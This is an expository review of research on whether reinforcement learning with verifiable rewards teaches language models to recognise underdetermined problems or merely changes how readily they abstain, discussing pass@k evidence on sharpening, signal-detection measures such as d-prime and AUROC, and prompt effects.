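# Abstention as a Capability or a Disposition: Can Reinforcement Learning Teach a Model to Recognise Underdetermined Problems?

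## The question and its terms

In research on language models, abstention means giving a final response that does not commit to an answer, such as "cannot be determined" or "I don't know". It is appropriate when a problem is underdetermined, meaning that the stated information is consistent with more than one answer. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve how language models reason. It is an open question whether this training can teach a model to recognise underdetermined problems or only changes how readily the model abstains.

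A puzzle about a race shows what recognising an underdetermined problem involves. Four runners finished without ties. Ana finished before Ben, Ben finished before Carla, and Carla finished before Dev. Did Ana finish before Dev? The answer is yes, because the three premises form a chain that allows only one finishing order. Without the middle premise, the puzzle is underdetermined, because the other two premises fit orders that give different answers. Ana beats Dev in the order Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, but Dev beats Ana in the order Carla, Dev, Ana, Ben.

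The shortened puzzle is also easy to get wrong. Six finishing orders fit it, and Ana beats Dev in five of them. A solver who pictures just one order will usually answer "yes" and notice nothing wrong. The answer is "no" only if Carla and Dev both finish ahead of the other two runners, and a solver will probably miss that order unless they look for a counterexample to "yes".

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a definition in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*. A quantity's value is known if it is the same in every complete situation that fits the given information. If several values remain possible, the problem is underspecified, their word for underdetermined. For instance, if we know only that an animal can swim, it could be a penguin or a dolphin. An earlier definition, in *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), is based on inference instead. It calls a problem underspecified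 if and only if the solver cannot infer the target value from what is given. In the paper's smallest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The equation is y = x₀ − 1, and the value of x₀ cannot be inferred.

Underdetermined problems differ from ambiguous and contradictory ones. An ambiguous question has several readings, each with its own answer, and Li and colleagues distinguish it from a question that has one reading but lacks a needed fact. A contradictory problem has premises that cannot all be true, so it has no possible answer, whereas an underdetermined problem has several. Some definitions group contradictory problems with underdetermined ones. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, call a question answerable when its context supports exactly one answer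 and under-specified otherwise. Read literally, "under-specified" then includes questions with no possible answer. The difference matters for training because detecting contradictory premises is a different task from detecting missing information.

### Two kinds of search

A solver looks for a derivation to answer the complete race puzzle. "Ana before Ben" and "Ben before Carla" give "Ana before Carla", which together with "Carla before Dev" gives the answer. To show that the shortened puzzle has no fixed answer, the solver has to produce two situations, one that rules out "yes" and one that rules out "no". This asymmetry is a standard point in logic. The Open Logic Project's textbook chapter *Reasoning about interpretations* explains that a single counter-interpretation shows an argument to be invalid, whereas showing validity requires reasoning about all interpretations.

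Automated provers make the division explicit. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a program that decides whether one equation about a binary operation implies another. It looks for a proof by rewriting expressions step by step, and for a counterexample mostly by trying small operation tables. For example, the law x ⋄ x = x does not imply x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x. Rewriting can never show this, but a table with two elements, 0 and 1, can. If a ⋄ b always equals a, the first law holds, but 0 ⋄ 1 is 0 and 1 ⋄ 0 is 1.

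For such equations, a classical theorem guarantees that either a proof or a counterexample exists, but not that a program with limited time will find it. Kissas therefore alternates between searching for a proof and searching for a counterexample, since either search can be unproductive when the opposite answer is true, and treats the question as still open when a search finds nothing. Similarly, a language model that has looked for a derivation and found none has not yet shown that none exists.

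A solver can also recognise an underdetermined problem without explicitly constructing rival situations. In the shortened race puzzle, a careful reader can notice that no premise connects Ana and Ben to Carla and Dev. Li and colleagues describe a general version of this check, a backward search that starts at the target and follows the constraints to the facts that would settle it. A model could also use simpler cues that only resemble recognition. For example, it could learn that puzzles with few premises tend to lack an answer, and it would then misjudge a puzzle whose only premise is "Ana finished before Dev".

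A person can say that a conclusion does not follow without being able to show why. *The empirical study of norms is just what we are missing*, an article on the psychology of reasoning, describes an experimental game that deals with this problem. A fairground character offers bets on conclusions, and a participant who bets that a conclusion does not follow must also construct a counterexample, meaning a situation in which both premises are true and the conclusion false. The same problem arises with language models, because almost any of them can produce the words "cannot be determined", with or without anything resembling a counterexample to support them.

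### What the training rewards

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet tuned to follow instructions or trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose final answers a program can check. The model samples several answers to a problem, the program marks each as right or wrong, and an update makes the answers marked right more probable and the others less probable.

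Suppose a developer includes the shortened race puzzle in training and sets "cannot be determined" as its correct answer. The model samples eight responses, of which two abstain and six answer "yes". The abstentions earn 1 and the others 0, for an average of 0.25. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm that Gu and colleagues use, compares each reward with the average of its group, so the abstentions are 0.75 above average and the "yes" answers 0.25 below. The update therefore makes abstaining more likely and "yes" less likely. The reward does not depend on why the model abstained, so both abstentions earn 1 even if the model worked out the order Carla, Dev, Ana, Ben in one and lost track of the puzzle and gave up in the other.

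Many training sets contain no such problems. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, observe that rewarding only correct final answers to well-posed problems gives a clear but incomplete signal, because users leave out rates, relations and definitions that an answer depends on. They add that abstention is only one acceptable response to a missing premise. Asked about Janet's eggs, a model could reply "one fewer than she started with", which conditions the answer on the unknown number, or ask how many she had. Either reply is more useful than "I don't know", but a strict count of refusals would miss both.

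Researchers disagree about what RLVR does to a model's abilities in general, and a review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the debate as unresolved. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, distinguish two mechanisms. Training may uncover successful behaviour that the base model rarely shows, or it may concentrate probability on good solutions that the model already produces readily. The second mechanism, which adds no new solutions, is called sharpening. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, call it the leading explanation of why models trained this way reason better. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives the opposing position the name "discovery view". On this view, RLVR can uncover reasoning patterns that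 the base model did not acquire in pretraining and does not produce under repeated sampling. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a version in which training on solvable sub-tasks lets the model assemble longer chains of reasoning that the base model lacked.

Both sides rely on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The argument is that if a base model finds the solution somewhere in a few hundred attempts, then training that makes it succeed on the first attempt has made it more reliable without adding a new solution. Matrenok and colleagues call such measures proxies, because a gain at large k does not prove that a model has found strategies outside its base model's range. The measure is also weak for questions whose only possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined", because a few guesses will often include the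 right one.

### Underdetermined or too hard

A model can also have reason to say "I don't know" when the answer is fixed. If the race had two hundred runners and a scrambled list of 199 premises that together settled the entire order, a model that lost its place in the chain would do well to decline, even though the question has exactly one answer. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat whether a problem has a solution and how difficult it is for a given model as independent axes. They ask the model to reply "unsolvable" when the problem is defective and "beyond capacity" when the problem exceeds the model's abilities. Their unsolvable problems are contradictory, not underdetermined, but the same distinction applies to underdetermined problems.

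To call the shortened puzzle underdetermined, a model needs to know that the premises allow both outcomes, whereas calling the two-hundred-runner puzzle too hard requires knowledge of its own ability, such as how often it gets chains of that length right. A stronger model may solve the long puzzle, but no model can settle the short one without the missing premise. A problem can also be both underdetermined and too hard. If one link is missing from the list of 199, a question about runners on either side of the gap has no fixed answer, although few solvers would notice.

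Common usage does not clearly separate problems that are too difficult for a model from problems that are underdetermined. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) applies "unsolvable" to questions that exceed a model's capability, and compares them to the last questions of a mathematics exam, which a student can often recognise at sight as out of reach. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) studies questions with defective premises, and its test prompt asks for "I don't know" if the model believes that information is missing or the problem is unsolvable. A model trained to say "I don't know" whenever its confidence is low might therefore appear to recognise missing premises while reacting only to difficulty. Safety refusals can look similar, but Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, treats them separately because a policy forbids an answer that the model could otherwise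 give. Such refusals do not show whether a problem has an answer.

### Disposition, capability and the case between

Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model answers "cannot be determined" in 4 of 100 samples on the shortened race puzzle and in 1 of 100 on the complete one. It answers "yes" to both nearly every time, so a single attempt at each would usually not reveal the difference. On the disposition reading, the model already distinguishes the two puzzles, but its threshold, the amount of evidence of a missing premise it needs before it abstains, is too high. Reinforcement learning could lower the threshold, or amplify the existing difference, without teaching the model anything new about logic. This is the counterpart of sharpening. It also fits RLVR, since an update can reinforce an abstention only if the model has sampled one.

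*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) formally describes such a disposition, which it calls a propensity. In its framework, more of a capability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a propensity has an ideal range and leads to failure when it is too weak or too strong. One of the paper's four test cases is the tendency to make claims about things one does not know rather than prudently hold back. Abstention fits the description of a propensity because a model that always abstains handles every underdetermined problem correctly but fails every answerable one.

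If the invented figures instead had the model abstaining on each puzzle in 4 samples out of 100, the model could still produce the phrase, but its use would be unrelated to whether a premise was missing. Lowering the threshold would produce more abstentions on both puzzles. The capability reading holds that this is the case that matters, and that training has to teach the model to tell the puzzles apart by instilling a habit of looking for a second situation that fits the premises, or some other reliable check. Supporters of this reading can argue that the check is part of reasoning and not a matter of manners. *Development and necessary norms of reasoning*, an article on how children come to reason, defines logical reasoning as grasping both that some inferences are certain and that others are not. For example, if dogs have four legs and an animal has four legs, it isn't certain that the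 animal is a dog, because it may be a cat. By that definition, a solver who can only carry out chains of certain inferences has learned half of logical reasoning.

Each reading may be right for different problems. A model might already distinguish Janet's eggs from a version that gives the starting number, yet be unable to distinguish two long logic puzzles that differ by one premise. A rise in correct abstentions does not by itself favour either reading, since it can result from a lower threshold for abstaining or from a better ability to tell underdetermined problems from answerable ones. The comparison must therefore also include the model's responses to answerable problems.

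A mixed case fits neither reading well. The model may contain the information that a premise is missing without using it in its answer. Gu and colleagues describe a visible form, which they call the detection-to-abstention gap, in which the model writes in its reasoning that the question lacks a needed fact, then assumes a value and gives a definite answer. In a less visible form, the model's hidden states, the numerical activations it computes while reading and writing, might differ systematically between complete and shortened puzzles even though its written output does not.

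Whether such a model has the capability depends on how "capability" is defined. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two conceptions. Under the first, a model has a capability if it performs reliably over a specified range of inputs, so a model that notes the gap and answers anyway falls short. Under the second, some part of the network only has to implement the function, whether or not that part is active, so the same model may qualify. For training, it is more useful to ask what has to change. If a model's internal signal never influences its output, training would have to connect the two. The model does not need a new way to detect missing premises, and a lower threshold would not help, because no threshold can separate the two puzzles while the signal has no effect on the response.

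## What pass@k experiments found about reinforcement learning

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. Then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k is the average of this probability over the problems in a test set. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts contributes 0.01 at k = 1 but 0.92 at k = 256. Large values of k therefore reveal solutions that a model produces too rarely to noticeably affect its pass@1 score.

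Nobody knows p exactly, and drawing just k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate. The standard method draws a larger number of samples, n, counts the c correct ones, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. If one of four samples is correct, for example, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 1/4 into the earlier formula would give 0.44, and that shortcut gives values that are too low on average.

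Training can raise pass@k for small k and lower it for large k. On a test with two problems, for example, a base model might solve problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. If training raises the rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to zero, pass@1 rises from 0.11 to 0.45, but pass@256 drops from almost 1 to 0.5 because the model can no longer solve B.

### Crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they mainly compared base models from the Qwen2.5 family (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained with RLVR. The benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. The largest k was 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023,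 the two benchmarks hardest to sample well, and 128 on most others.

The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. On AIME 2024, one trained model started nearly 30% ahead of its base model but lost that lead as k increased.

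Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others. As training continued, its one-attempt score kept rising while its score at 256 attempts fell.

| Qwen2.5-7B on unseen Omni-MATH problems | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
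| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The crossing is less uniform than this table suggests. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three scored between 69.2% and 69.7% at k = 256 on the same test, level with the base model or slightly above it. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six finished above the base model, by at most a little more than a point. These results support the weaker claim that training more than doubled the one-attempt score and left the score at 256 attempts almost unchanged, rather than the claim that training shrinks what a model can solve.

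Yue and colleagues interpret this as reweighting, or sharpening, partly because the two models solve largely the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one stretch of a programming benchmark, the trained model solved 20 problems, and the base model solved all but one of them. The distribution of success rates also supports this interpretation. After training, more problems had rates near 100%, fewer had low rates such as 10% or 20%, and more had a rate of exactly zero.

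Another reason comes from perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive word of a text. The base model's perplexities for the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for its own responses, so the base model was already likely to write such responses. This check used only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model per problem, and is much weaker evidence than the curves.

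Yue and colleagues also tested two other explanations. An RLVR-trained model's outputs vary less, which might by itself reduce the number of problems it solves in many attempts. When they raised the randomness of its sampling until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k curve rose slightly but stayed below the base model's. They also tested a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, a method called distillation. Its curve was above the base model's at every k. Pass@k can therefore detect an expansion in the problems a model can solve, so the flat results for RLVR are not simply a limitation of the measure.

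### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts a correct final answer however the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the correct one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, for problems that the models rarely solved. For 24 of the 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved in under 5% of attempts, at least one chain was valid. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, it had at least one valid chain for five of six.

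In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used CoT-Pass@K, which keeps the pass@k estimator but replaces c with the number of samples in which both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR, at up to 1,024 attempts. There were too many chains to read by hand, so a smaller language model judged each one several times, and the researchers manually checked some of its verdicts on difficult problems.

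Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as before. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the problems. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the two models differed little because the base model soon found valid solutions too. On Minerva, training brought no improvement, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's physics questions and free-form answers, which were absent from the training data.

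Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. If one chain of reasoning in five is valid, and valid chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed chains 30% of the time, the average reward is 0.42. Valid chains earn 0.48 more than average and flawed chains 0.12 less, so the update favours valid chains even though the reward depends only on the answer. The argument holds only if valid chains succeed more often than flawed ones, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when a bias from pretraining happens to produce the right answer.

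This mechanism is compatible with reweighting, because it can make valid chains more common only if the model already samples some. The lasting gap on AIME shows that the base model produces valid solutions to those problems less often than it produces correct answers, but not that it never produces them. Wen and colleagues tested one pair of models, only on mathematics, and relied on a judge they describe as fallible.

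Their own training run also shows that the effect is slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of those responses still had flawed reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem on hard training examples, where correct answers often rested on serious errors, such as listing cases incorrectly, and reasoning quality stayed low as training continued.

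### When training goes beyond the base model

In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University accept that reinforcement learning often only sharpens what a model can already do, but attribute this to training setups with response limits below about 8,000 tokens (words or word fragments), narrow sets of problems, and rewards of only 0 or 1. Under these conditions, the easiest way to get more reward is to find a response that works and repeat it. Yue and colleagues trained under similar conditions, with 2,000 mathematics problems, right-or-wrong rewards and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

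Setlur and Kumar tested hard problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 attempts after supervised fine-tuning (training on example solutions). They report that a version trained with denser rewards, which give credit for progress during a solution, solved many of these problems, while training with rewards for the final answer alone rarely had that effect.

Some researchers also propose that 0/1 rewards can produce new behaviour. Many models can check a proposed solution more reliably than they can find one. A response that proposes a solution, checks it and revises it several times is therefore more likely to end with a correct answer, so training reinforces longer chains of these steps. The base model could already do each step, but it very rarely wrote the whole chain.

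*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tests a related idea with artificial algebra. In one of its four systems, letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25, and combining two codes means adding them position by position, wrapping round after Z. For example, combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families were trained only on single operations, then tested on expressions with two to five. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable, defined as correct in at least one attempt in eight. The average success rate on these problems rose to about 60%.

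The models learned no new operation, but problems that had seemed out of reach became practical because success rates multiply across steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes all five steps of a problem in about 0.24% of attempts (0.3⁵). If training raises the rate per step to 70%, it completes all five in about 17%.

Whether this refutes the sharpening view depends on how many attempts the model should get. A problem with a success rate of 0.24% has only about a 27% chance of yielding a correct answer within 128 attempts, but about a 92% chance within 1,024. The model could probably have solved some of the "unsolvable" problems on rare attempts that a larger sample would have found. A defender of sharpening can also point out that the individual steps improved just as that view predicts. The experiment is still strong evidence that training made a practical difference,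 because nobody would run a thousand attempts to get one answer, and a deployed model would have no reliable way to pick out the correct one.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in group-based training. When all sampled responses to a problem are wrong, each reward equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from the problems that most need a new approach. The method samples each training problem 256 times to find the limit of what the model can solve. It then fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, trains it with ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeats the cycle three times.

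Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues count 538 cases in which a base model failed a test problem on all 256 attempts, and report that the curriculum made 226 of them solvable. The count of 538 should be treated as approximate, because it includes 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while that model's benchmark scores imply 53.

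The average for ordinary RLVR also hides large differences between models. On AIME 2025, ordinary RLVR raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than the curriculum produced, but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 20% to 10%. The competition has only 30 problems, so each accounts for more than three percentage points. The curriculum result suggests that reinforcement learning can build on a few outside examples. It does not show that reinforcement learning alone can exceed the base model, because the method includes solutions from a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve.

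### Where the losses fall

A model can gain new solutions even when its pass@256 stays flat or falls, since it may lose others at the same time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through standard RLVR, without a teacher. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a growing number of others were no longer solved. Training only on problems where none of eight responses had been correct raised pass@256 above the base model's level, presumably because some of these problems later yielded a correct response. Training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256. These results are the most direct challenge to a strict reading of Yue and colleagues, because the total they measured can hide both gains and losses.

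Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls the crossing "pass@k inversion" and finds the losses on problems that the base model solves, but rarely. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, about 92% of groups of eight responses contain no correct one for the update to reinforce. Updates on other problems change the same network and can make the correct solution even rarer. In Zhou's diagnostic test of 3,000 problems, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 39 percentage points on these rarely solved problems. For any training problem that the base model failed eight times, Zhou then replaced the reward with a penalty for departing from the base model's behaviour, and the loss disappeared.

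The mechanism is plausible, and *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a similar crossing mathematically for a simplified model. But Zhou's figures need independent confirmation. Zhou's scores for the base model and for one ordinary training run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on two benchmarks, at both k = 1 and k = 256. Zhou describes these scores as direct measurements, although Zhou's run lasted 1,000 updates and Yue's only 150. For the diagnostic test, Zhou also reports 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group but only 201 among all problems.

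### Where the dispute stands

For problems with a determinate answer, most of what standard RLVR adds at k = 1 appears to be reliability. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a small practitioner's test on Qwen3-14B, found that the trained model scored about five points higher than the base model at k = 4 to 16 but lower at k = 64. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates two further effects that pass@1 combines, finishing within the length limit and solving something new. It counts a problem as newly solved only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got them all wrong, and it finds that such gains are rare. This test can overcount new solutions, since a model with a 10% success rate on a problem would fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, so the rarity of these gains is stronger evidence that training seldom produces new solutions.

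Evidence from models' internal representations is still narrow. Bangera and Gupta followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on grade-school arithmetic and found that its internal representations of reasoning errors did not change. They limit their conclusion to that model and task.

The stronger claim, that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond its base, has less support. The algebra experiment and the study of overtraining both found problems that became solvable without a teacher. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as new, since the algebra results can be read as sharpening of single steps or as a new ability to solve whole problems. Part of it is empirical, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) addresses this part by comparing rewards for correct answers with rewards that only sharpen, within the same training framework.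 *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as debated.

All of this evidence comes from tasks where a single guess is unlikely to be correct. A random guess at an AIME answer is right one time in a thousand, and a program almost never passes every unit test by accident. Yue and colleagues even removed the multiple-choice questions from their visual benchmarks. None of these experiments tested a response such as "cannot be determined".

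## Why pass@k cannot measure recognition of underdetermined problems

A model can get an almost perfect pass@k score on underdetermined problems without being able to tell them from answerable ones. For example, if a hypothetical Model A abstains with probability 0.02 on every problem, its abstentions are no evidence that a premise is missing. If Model B abstains with probability 0.30 on underdetermined problems and 0.01 on answerable ones, its abstentions are good evidence of a missing premise.

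If abstaining counts as the correct response to an underdetermined problem, Model A's pass@256 on these problems is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99.4%. Model B's is 1 − 0.70²⁵⁶, or effectively 100%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on an underdetermined problem, one attempt | 2% | 30% |
| Abstains on an answerable problem, one attempt | 2% | 1% |
| Abstains at least once in 256 attempts, underdetermined | 99.4% | 100% |
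| Abstains at least once in 256 attempts, answerable | 99.4% | 92.4% |

Scoring the answerable problems in the same way hardly helps. Over 256 attempts, Model A wrongly abstains at least once on 99.4% of these problems and Model B on 92.4%, because even a 1% chance of abstaining on each attempt makes at least one abstention very likely. The models differ clearly only in their single-attempt rates.

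The usual argument for sharpening assumes that answers are hard to guess, so it is much weaker for abstention. Any base model that occasionally writes "cannot be determined" will succeed on underdetermined problems within a few hundred attempts. Training that turned Model A into Model B would teach the model a distinction it had lacked, but it would raise pass@256 by only about half a percentage point, so it would look like sharpening.

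*INFUSER* (2026), which describes a method for training reasoning models, leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k curves, much as Yue and colleagues did with their visual benchmarks. Abstention is even easier to guess than a multiple-choice answer, because the same phrase is correct for every underdetermined problem.

### Hits and false abstentions

A better measure has to use both kinds of problem. The hit rate, H, is the share of underdetermined problems on which the model abstains, and the false-abstention rate, FA, is the share of answerable problems on which it abstains. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, combines the two rates into a measure of discrimination called d-prime:

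d′ = z(H) − z(FA).

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. In the theory's simplest version, each problem gives the model some evidence that a premise is missing, and the model abstains when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The amount of evidence follows one bell curve for underdetermined problems and another, equally wide, for answerable ones. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations.

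For Model A, the two rates are equal, so d′ is 0. For Model B, it is −0.52 − (−2.33), or about 1.8. A companion measure, the criterion, locates the threshold:

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

A positive criterion means that the model is biased against abstaining. Both models have this bias, with criteria of about 2.1 for Model A and about 1.4 for Model B, but only Model B discriminates between underdetermined problems and others.

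Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show why a single accuracy figure can hide this difference. They studied when models decide to act, for example by calling an external tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. This is the average of a model's accuracy on examples where it should call the tool and its accuracy on examples where it should not. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The two models separated the examples about equally well, but Gemma needed to call the tool more often and Phi less often.

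D-prime (d′) needs a correction when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses the log-linear correction, which in its standard form adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The corrected d′ depends on the size of the test. A model with a 30% hit rate and no false abstentions gets a d′ of about 2.1 if the test has 100 problems of each kind, and about 2.8 if it has 1,000. A large d′ based on very few false abstentions is therefore imprecise.

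### Ranking problems by their abstention probability

AUROC does not assume bell curves. For each problem, a researcher estimates the probability that the model abstains, usually by sampling many responses. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen underdetermined problem has a higher abstention probability than a randomly chosen answerable one, with ties counted as half. Model A has the same abstention probability on every problem, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B's is 1, because every underdetermined problem ranks above every answerable one. An AUROC of 1 is compatible with Model B's modest d′ of 1.8 because d′ measures how well one response separates the two kinds of problem, while AUROC here uses many responses to each problem.

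A real model's probability of abstaining varies among problems of the same kind. The next table, again with invented figures, gives abstention probabilities for the earlier problems about Janet's eggs, the four-runner race and the two-hundred-runner race. The "Before" column shows the probabilities before training, and the other columns show two possible results of training.

| Problem | Before | Common shift | Re-ranking |
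|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs, starting number missing | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Long race, one link missing | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Short race, middle premise missing | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Long race, complete | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Short race, complete | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Eggs, complete | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| Average hit rate | 18% | 69% | 27% |
| Average false-abstention rate | 2% | 26% | 2% |
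| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 |

There are nine ways to pair an underdetermined problem with an answerable one. Before training, the model is more likely to abstain on the underdetermined problem in eight of them, which gives an AUROC of 8/9, or 0.89. In the remaining pair, the short race with a missing premise ranks just below the complete long race. The model presumably abstains on the long race because it is difficult.

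The common shift multiplies the odds of abstaining, p/(1 − p), by 20 on every problem. This adds the same constant, log 20, to every problem's log-odds, which leaves their order unchanged. Since log-odds always rise with probability, the order of the probabilities is unchanged too. AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays at exactly 0.89 while the hit rate almost quadruples.

A common shift therefore changes the model's disposition. The model abstains more readily, but its abstentions distinguish underdetermined problems from the others no better than before. The same shift would raise Model A's abstention probability from 2% to 29% on every problem. In a study that reported only hits, Model A would appear to have almost caught up with Model B.

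The re-ranking column shows a much smaller rise in hits, from 18% to 27%, but re-ranking corrects the one misplaced pair. Similar corrections on problems not used in training would show a change in discrimination. Corrections on the training problems could come from memory.

AUROC is safer than d′ for this comparison. If Model B's odds of abstaining are multiplied by 20, its hit rate rises to 90% and its false-abstention rate to 17%. Its AUROC is still 1, but its d′ rises from 1.8 to 2.2, because a constant shift in log-odds does not change the z-scores of both rates equally. A small difference in d′ between two models that abstain at very different rates may therefore not reflect a difference in discrimination.

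Dong and colleagues show that training can produce something close to a pure common shift. They steered a model by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations, which made it more likely to act, and then trained an unsteered copy to imitate the steered model's answers. They did this with four models and tested them on six other benchmarks. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they scored. AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value on the five benchmarks where they could compute it from answer probabilities.

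In QuestBench, one of these benchmarks, the models had to say whether they had enough information to answer. After the training, Qwen3-8B was readier to say that it did, and its balanced accuracy rose by about four percentage points. The model was initially too cautious, so lowering its threshold for saying this was enough to raise its accuracy.

Dong and colleagues also trained the models directly on correct answers to questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. On unseen questions of the same type, accuracy rose by 17 to 24 percentage points and discrimination improved in all four models. But on the other benchmarks, the direction of the effects varied between models, and training on shuffled labels produced changes of similar size. The improvement in discrimination therefore appears limited to the type of question used in training. This is a reason to test recognition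 of underdetermined problems on types not used in training, for example by training on race puzzles and testing on arithmetic.

### What a ranking can miss

A ranking describes how a model behaves under one prompt. A model might abstain equally rarely on well-posed and underdetermined problems when the prompt only asks for a solution, but separate them well when the prompt mentions that information may be missing. If reinforcement learning then produced the same separation under the plain prompt, AUROC would rise, but training would have made an existing ability available without a special request rather than created a new one.

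Gupta and Tanwisuth measured how prompts affect a related behaviour, the refusal of unsafe requests. They tested 13 models under eight families of system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before a user's request. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that emphasised refusal (average criterion 0.30) than under prompts that emphasised direct answers (0.55). D-prime changed less, averaging 2.46 under the prompts for direct answers and 2.25 under prompts that asked for supporting evidence. The direction of such differences varied between models.

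These results suggest that prompts mostly move the threshold, but the results concern safety, and three of the models answered no more than 30 requests each. Prompts may have a different effect when a premise is missing, because a prompt that mentions this possibility could lead the model to look for a missing premise when it otherwise would not. Before crediting training with a new ability, a researcher should test the untrained model under several prompts, including some that explicitly allow abstention.

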